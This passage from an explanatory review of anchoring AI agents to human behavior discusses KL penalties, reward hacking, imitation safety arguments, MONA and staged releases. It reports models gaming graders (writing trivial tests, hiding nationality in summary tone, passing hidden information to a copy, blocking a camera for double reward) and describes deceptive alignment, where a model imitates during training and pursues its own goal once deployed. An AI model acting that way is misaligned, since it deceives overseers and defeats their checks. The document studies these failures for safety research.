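The researchers also tried to make supervised training cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For the digit task, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers and trained a model on those. It forgot even less than the model trained by reinforcement learning, so distance from the starting model seems to matter more than the training method.

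Lai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry task by training one model only on its own correct answers and another on outside examples that included wrong answers. The first retained about as much old knowledge as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the second forgot about as much as one trained with supervised learning. This is fairly direct evidence against Lai and colleagues' explanation, at least for this task.

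These results suggest that dropping a KL penalty is safer than one might expect, but researchers still need to measure forgetting. A long training run can still move the learner far from its starting point, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models. Average benchmark scores can also hide losses of rare skills like those Wu and colleagues measured.

A developer can estimate the forward divergence by sampling the original model's answers to new-task prompts and measuring how much less likely the learner is than the original model to give them. This comparison requires the original model, not an anchor from a later reset.

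### Variety when nobody is sure of the reward

Training that rewards a single best answer does little to keep a model producing several good ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a collapse in the variety of a model's word choices can make further training ineffective or even harmful. Earlier sections covered how an anchor, a different penalty or a changed goal can slow this loss. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to want variety that doesn't depend on human behavior, which is that committing to one answer is risky when the developer isn't sure what the right reward is.

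A small case shows the idea. Suppose that 60% of users want answer A, the rest want B, and the model can't tell which kind of user is asking. If it gives one answer, it should always choose A, which satisfies 60%. Now suppose it draws two answers independently and the user needs only one of them to be right. If it chooses A with probability $p$, the share of satisfied users is

$$0.6\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+0.4\,\big[1-p^2\big]$$

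The chance that at least one of two answers is right is highest, at 76%, when $p=0.6$, so the best policy matches the users' own split. The paper proposes training with a distribution over possible rewards and an objective that scores sets of answers, and it reports that the resulting variety doesn't sacrifice expected reward. In the small case, however, a single answer would be right only 52% of the time, so whether variety is worth having depends on how many answers the user will see.

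Anchoring to human behavior would keep whatever variety people show, including variety that nobody needs. The alternative lets the developer choose how much uncertainty the model should allow for, but the developer then has to describe that uncertainty correctly.

### Whether imitating people is itself a safeguard

Some researchers value human behavior because it limits what an AI system might do, apart from any skill or convention it teaches. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that power would accept everyone's death. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, and a better learner should be less likely to make such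 an obvious error.

They answer six arguments to the contrary. Four of them suppose that:

- a predictor would need a goal-directed part to steer its attention, and that part would seek control
- a planner simulated inside the predictor would escape into the world
- the predictor would treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI and follow the plot
- intelligent beings that the predictor imagines as the source of its data would manipulate its predictions.

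The other two depend less on unusual scenarios, and they bear more directly on how neural networks learn.

David Krueger suggested in 2019 that pursuing a goal optimally may be a simpler idea than pursuing it the way a person would. An imitator that sees people working toward a goal might learn the simpler idea and pursue the goal by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator's model has to fit all of its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Human planning is often good but, in their words, "a bit lazy", and nobody in the data seizes control of the world to make sure that a task succeeds.

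This reply is strong for an imitator that has finished learning but weaker partway through training, since a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct such an error if a small change would fit the data better. That seems likely in situations the data cover, but a developer would have less reason to rely on it in situations far from any in the demonstrations.

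The other objection adapts an argument by Hubinger and colleagues about *deceptive alignment*. Suppose part of the network has a goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter make two replies:

1. Training gives such a part no reason to represent a world that continues after the current prediction. The part exists only because it helps to predict human behavior, and before deployment it has never seen its choices affect anything outside that calculation.
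2. The network would also have to contain a part that does the imitating. During training, the scheming part's only useful job would be to approve the imitator's output. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually wear the scheming part away.

They consider the second reply less than conclusive because it depends on the network's design. If the two parts share many of their parameters, it is harder to say what training would remove. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues' original examples involved reinforcement learning, and that critics had extended the argument to imitation without showing that it still applied.

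That last point limits how reassuring Cohen and Hutter's argument is about an anchored agent, which is an optimizer held near an imitator. They set their conclusion in "stark contrast" to the risk from reinforcement learners that plan over the long term. Cohen also helped prove the theorem, described in the previous section, that a KL limit may not stop such a learner from doing what no demonstrator would do. Reward training also weakens both replies to the deception argument. An agent that practices long tasks does see its actions affect later events, and practice reinforces whatever part of the network uses that knowledge to earn more reward.

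An agent with a very strong anchor and short tasks is close to an imitator. The argument for imitation applies less as the anchor weight falls, and developers can't use it to find the weight at which the agent stops being safe.

### When the closest imitation is a failure

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, questions imitation for a different reason in his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*. His main worry is that machines and people have different abilities, so an exact copy is usually impossible and the nearest possible copy may be useless. He accepts imitation's main attraction, that a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. He also answers the objection that people are bad at some tasks machines do well by suggesting that people use AI tools while they give the demonstrations.

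In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile falls over. A robot needs about 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the person never stacks slowly, so the robot's most accurate imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

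Always failing has a reverse KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats, from the person's behavior. If a model of the person gives slow stacking a probability of one in a million, always stacking slowly has a divergence of 13.8 nats. A robot that minimizes this divergence chooses between the two in proportion to their probabilities under the model, so it fails more than 99.99% of the time. Minimizing the forward divergence doesn't help, because the robot can't match the fast successes under any policy and can only improve the term for matching the failures.

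If stacking earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the robot instead prefers slow stacking at any anchor weight below $1/\ln 50{,}000$, or about 0.09, by the threshold formula. Christiano, who didn't use the formula, similarly considered some form of maximization the sensible response, either by inferring what the person wants to achieve or by having people rate the agent's actions. But he remained interested in repairing imitation because maximization has its own dangers. The next section describes one of his attempts.

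The example matters most for robots, whose bodies differ from ours. A language model can produce any text a person can type, so it never faces a strict version of this problem, but it may still lack a skill that the writer had. A model that copies the form of a careful proof but can't check each step will make errors and state them confidently. A penalty for departing from human proofs may also make it less likely to write out extra checks that people don't need.

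### Faults in the behavior worth copying

An anchor can also keep human faults from being corrected. Suppose that 80% of people repeat a misconception, 20% give the true answer, and graders can't tell which is right. If both answers therefore get equal reward, the learner at the optimum also repeats the misconception 80% of the time. If a better grader gives the true answer 0.1 more reward, the learner still gives the misconception more often unless the anchor's weight is below $0.1/\ln 4$, or about 0.07.

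People also lie, break promises and cut corners, and an accurate model of them will sometimes do the same. Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns only extinction, so an imitator could meet their standard and still be too dishonest to trust with a company's accounts.

The human record is also least informative about the situations where a very capable agent would matter most. Nobody has ever held total control over humanity, so an imitator has no example of seizing it, and there is little evidence about how people would behave with far more power than anyone has had. Anchoring an agent to human behavior in such a situation means relying on the model's extrapolation of what people would do.

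## Safeguards to set up before loosening the anchor

Lowering the anchor weight weakens all of the anchor's protections at once, so a developer needs a substitute for each one the agent still depends on. Some possible substitutes have worked in several experiments, but one exists only as a proof.

| Protection | Possible substitute | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving skills | Keep correct answers or demonstrations in the training data | Small language models, simulated robots and real ones |
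| Compatibility with people | Use a cloned human policy as a training partner | Diplomacy against people; Hanabi with programs standing in for people |
| Limiting damage from a wrong reward | Collect new judgments, penalize unfamiliar situations, or reward only steps that an overseer approves in advance | Language models of up to 35 billion parameters; simulations; two-step language tasks |
| Caution in unfamiliar situations | An imitator that asks for help | A proof, with no working version |

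Training with a cloned partner uses human data without penalizing the agent for acting differently from people. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent that learned to respond to a clone, did almost as well against people as the anchored agents did. But neither a training partner nor rehearsed examples will correct a faulty reward. Safeguards for that include gradient regularization and the methods below.

### Collecting new judgments

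As the learner improves, more of its answers fall in the high-scoring range, where the reward network had few examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that scores in this range can stop matching human preferences. The usual remedy is to have people compare the current learner's answers, retrain the reward network on their choices, and then continue training the learner. The survey calls this effective but expensive and slow.

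In the four-round experiment described earlier, Wolf and colleagues added comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. With the first reward network, the true reward fell below zero once the learner was more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at such distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and training one reward network on all the comparisons worked better than averaging the networks from several rounds. The runs kept a weak KL penalty, so they don't show that new judgments can replace the anchor entirely.

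In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried a less resource-intensive way to update the reward network. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward network trained on psychologists' preferences. The model's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a creative-writing run, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

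The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of replies illustrating the counseling model's bad habits to the 30,000 or so original examples, retrained the reward network and started again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the exploits were new. The network's accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it could not have been used to predict the exploits before or after retraining.

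This is good evidence that patching a reward network once, against known exploits, isn't enough. It is much weaker evidence against collecting new human judgments, because no human judged the added pairs. The researchers selected the "better" reply in each pair automatically, requiring only that it show none of the known habits and score well with the old network.

Updating the penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a large language model searched 32 recent answers and their scores for habits that the reward network seemed to favor, and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every answer and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each listed habit it contained. The counseling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The final creative writing score was 60.5, compared with 54.8 without the penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also judged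 the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method, but a different judge ranked the runs in the same order.

The method can find only habits that have already appeared in the answers, and checking every answer takes extra computation. Updating a grader also has risks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a learner and its grader can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also warns that a learner can exploit a grader trained only on the system's own judgments. People therefore have to keep providing some of the comparisons.

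### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

An ordinary anchor compares what the learner and the reference policy would do in the same situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares their *occupancy measures*, which are how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. In the paper's simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference looked similar action by action, but the small differences added up and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

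Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r$ across the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the learner's gains over that policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left[G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right]$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the ratio of how often the learner reaches a situation to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the situations the learner encounters, minus one. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the learner seeks out situations the reference policy rarely reaches.

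With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the bound guarantees a true improvement as long as $\chi^2$ is below 2.78. The learner would reach that limit by spending about 18% of its time in a situation where the reference policy spends 1%, or only 0.17% in one where the reference policy spends a millionth. Under a KL penalty, the second shift would measure about 0.01 nats.

The researchers tested the method in simulations where agents trained without the penalty were known to exploit the reward. In the traffic task, a few automated cars drove among human drivers and were rewarded for the average speed of traffic. They learned to block an on-ramp, which kept the highway moving but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. The table shows the true reward, and higher is better.

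| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

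The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in every row. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, because it is still an anchor and discourages new situations even when they would be improvements. These are median results at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward, so a developer without a reliable measure of true reward would have to guess what strength to use.

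The penalty is also hard to compute, because a second network, the discriminator, has to estimate how much more often the learner reaches each situation than the reference policy does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little, so the learner still reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training it longer greatly reduced this. They also trained policies against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improved worst-case results in their simulations. Their bound on the true gain is tighter than the earlier one, but both reach zero at the same divergence, so the learner still can't move any further from the reference policy without losing the guarantee.

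For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the occupancy and action penalties are the same. The method is more relevant to robots and to language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it on such language models.

### Approving steps in advance

Some exploits take several steps, none of which looks wrong alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that a KL penalty is a poor defense against these because the distance it measures has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the agent's incentive to set up later rewards. In situation $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

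$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards the agent actually goes on to receive.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, and its code scored well on them but poorly on a hidden set. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

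In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances as leaving "very little disposable income". With MONA, changing the stated nationality made no difference to the model's performance, which was about as good as possible without using nationality.

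Approval has to be based on a prediction rather than an observed outcome. In an experiment that based approval on the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the agent learned to pass hidden information to the copy, and the exploit returned.

MONA can still produce an agent that outperforms its demonstrators. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action. The agent then chooses the best next step given expert play afterward, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent repeating this does at least as well as the expert. But the agent can't learn a plan whose value the overseer fails to foresee. If the overseer expects one move to succeed 60% of the time and another 40%, the agent learns the first, even if its own later play would have made the second succeed 90% of the time. The researchers say MONA would probably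 miss AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players.

It also does not address exploits that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

The quality of approval may be the main obstacle. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reexamines a third MONA experiment, in which an agent on a small grid can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. In the original data, the exploit appeared in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA and perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned predictor, the exploit still never appeared, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% in the original. Heath's runs used at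 most about 3,000 training steps instead of around a million, and most settings were run only once. An agent that has barely learned the task has little chance to exploit it, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

### An imitator that asks for help

None of these methods guarantees that an agent will avoid what its demonstrators would never do. An ordinary anchor doesn't either, because an imitator assigns some probability to actions it can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues proved how a learner could exploit this, and they also describe an imitator without this weakness.

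A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, action B 40%, 50% and 59.9%, and action C 0%, 0% and 0.1%. An imitator that averages them gives C about 0.03%, and a learner could raise that to certainty with a KL divergence of 8 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives A 40%, B 40% and C 0%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a person what to do.

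The guarantee carries over to the demonstrator in two steps. If the set contains a correct model $\mu$ of the demonstrator, the lowest probability in the set can never be higher than the demonstrator's own. A learner $\pi$ is therefore at least as far from the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ as from the demonstrator:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)$$

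Any limit on the right-hand side also limits the left-hand side, and an action that the demonstrator never takes has an infinite penalty.

The requests for help become rarer over time. The proof shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, which would allow, for example, a probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$. At that rate, the agent would make about 6,600 requests in the first million steps, so somebody has to be available to answer.

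Nobody can yet build this imitator at scale, because the proof assumes a search over every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. The set of candidate programs also has to be wide enough to include the correct one. If the correct program is 1,000 bits long and the developer wants 99% confidence, the set has to admit programs with as little as about $10^{-303}$ of the total weight. Several neural networks trained on the same data could stand in for the set, but they might all share a mistake, which would make the lowest probability among them wrong too. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that approach where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the method to allow only moderately superhuman performance, since it forbids everything the demonstrators would never do, including actions that would work better.

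### Meeting halfway

The previous section described a robot that stacks blocks more slowly than a person, so that its closest imitation of the person is to knock them over. Paul Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to demonstrate in a way the robot can copy. He wanted a method between imitation and *approval*, where approval means that an agent takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest. Approval suits agents too weak to fool the overseer, and imitation suits agents strong enough to copy people well. A real agent may be able to fool the overseer but not to copy people well.

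The scheme is a game with three players. Hugh, a person, always completes the task but tries to make his work look like the AI's. Arthur, the AI, tries to make its work look like Hugh's. Eva, another AI, guesses whose work is whose. In the block example, Eva could identify Hugh by his speed and Arthur by its failures, so Hugh would learn to stack slowly and Arthur would learn to stack successfully. Arthur is rewarded only for being mistaken for Hugh, not for consequences in the world, and a disastrous action would give it away.

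The scheme can teach Arthur a task only if Hugh and Arthur can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the scheme can't teach Arthur to move.

One objection is that this scheme is no better than imitation and may combine the weaknesses of both approaches. That is largely right for an agent that has already surpassed its demonstrators. Hugh has to be able to do the task, so Arthur can't learn anything beyond him. The scheme improves on imitation only where Arthur can't copy Hugh directly because their abilities differ. To get past human level, Christiano proposes giving Hugh AI assistants and repeating the process as they improve, but he is less certain how often that would work. The essay reports no experiments, but it notes that similar games in machine learning require Eva and Arthur to stay roughly equal in skill.

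### A staged release with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A warehouse robot learned parcel sorting from human operators, who place 80% of parcels correctly. It now places 84% correctly at an anchor weight of 0.2, and a branch test suggests that the anchor is limiting its performance. Its training reward is based on camera checks of whether each parcel is in the right place.

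The developer plans to halve the weight in stages and writes down the rules for stopping before the first one. In each stage, the robot trains until its reward levels off, and then takes three tests:

- People inspect 2,000 placements. The improvement over the previous stage has to be clearly above zero, or the extra freedom isn't worth having.
- The robot repeats eight older tasks, 500 times each. A drop of more than 5 percentage points on any task, measured from the start of the whole procedure, stops the release. Measuring from the previous stage would let small losses add up unnoticed.
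- Simulated people cross the robot's path 3,000 times. More than 12 close passes, twice the starting number, stops the release. If the simulation goes well, trained staff repeat a smaller version with an emergency stop.

| Measure | Start, weight 0.2 | Stage 1, weight 0.1 | Stage 2, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's score | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Correct placements on inspection | 84% | 87% | 90% |
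| Largest drop on an older task | n/a | 2 points | 3 points |
| Close passes in 3,000 encounters | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Decision | | Continue | Roll back |

Stage 1 passes. The gain in correct placements has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so the gain is probably real. The developer saves a checkpoint containing the robot's policy, the critic, the optimizer state and the original anchor.

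In stage 2 the robot's sorting improves again, but it also reaches past people more often. The developer returns to the stage 1 checkpoint, adds a direct penalty for moving close to a person, and tries a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.05. Raising the weight and continuing from the stage 2 policy would be faster, but the robot might keep reaching past people.

The tests can miss substantial declines in performance. The limit of 12 would detect a doubling in the true rate of close passes only about 42% of the time, and a tripling about 90% of the time. If a developer reran the test once after a failure and accepted a pass on either attempt, a doubling would go undetected 82% of the time. After a failed stage, the developer should therefore change the robot before testing it again. The limit on older tasks would detect a real drop of 8 points about nine times in ten, but a drop of 5 points only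 half the time.

Experiments support some of this procedure. The counseling and creative-writing runs show why the inspection has to be independent of the training reward. Wolf and colleagues had trouble recovering over-optimized learners, which supports returning to an earlier checkpoint, although they tested only small language models. The late drops in the *ANCHOR* runs are a reason to keep testing after the weight stops changing.

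The rest of the procedure is a matter of judgment. The annealing experiments lowered the weight on a timetable, without pausing to audit the agent or comparing halving with other step sizes. The three-action example showed that equal halvings can have very unequal effects, so a developer might take smaller steps once behavior starts to change quickly. Resetting the reference in the middle of a stage would also loosen the anchor without changing its weight, so each reset has to be its own stage. The limits of 5 points and 12 close passes depend on how much harm the warehouse can accept, which experiments on anchors can't determine.
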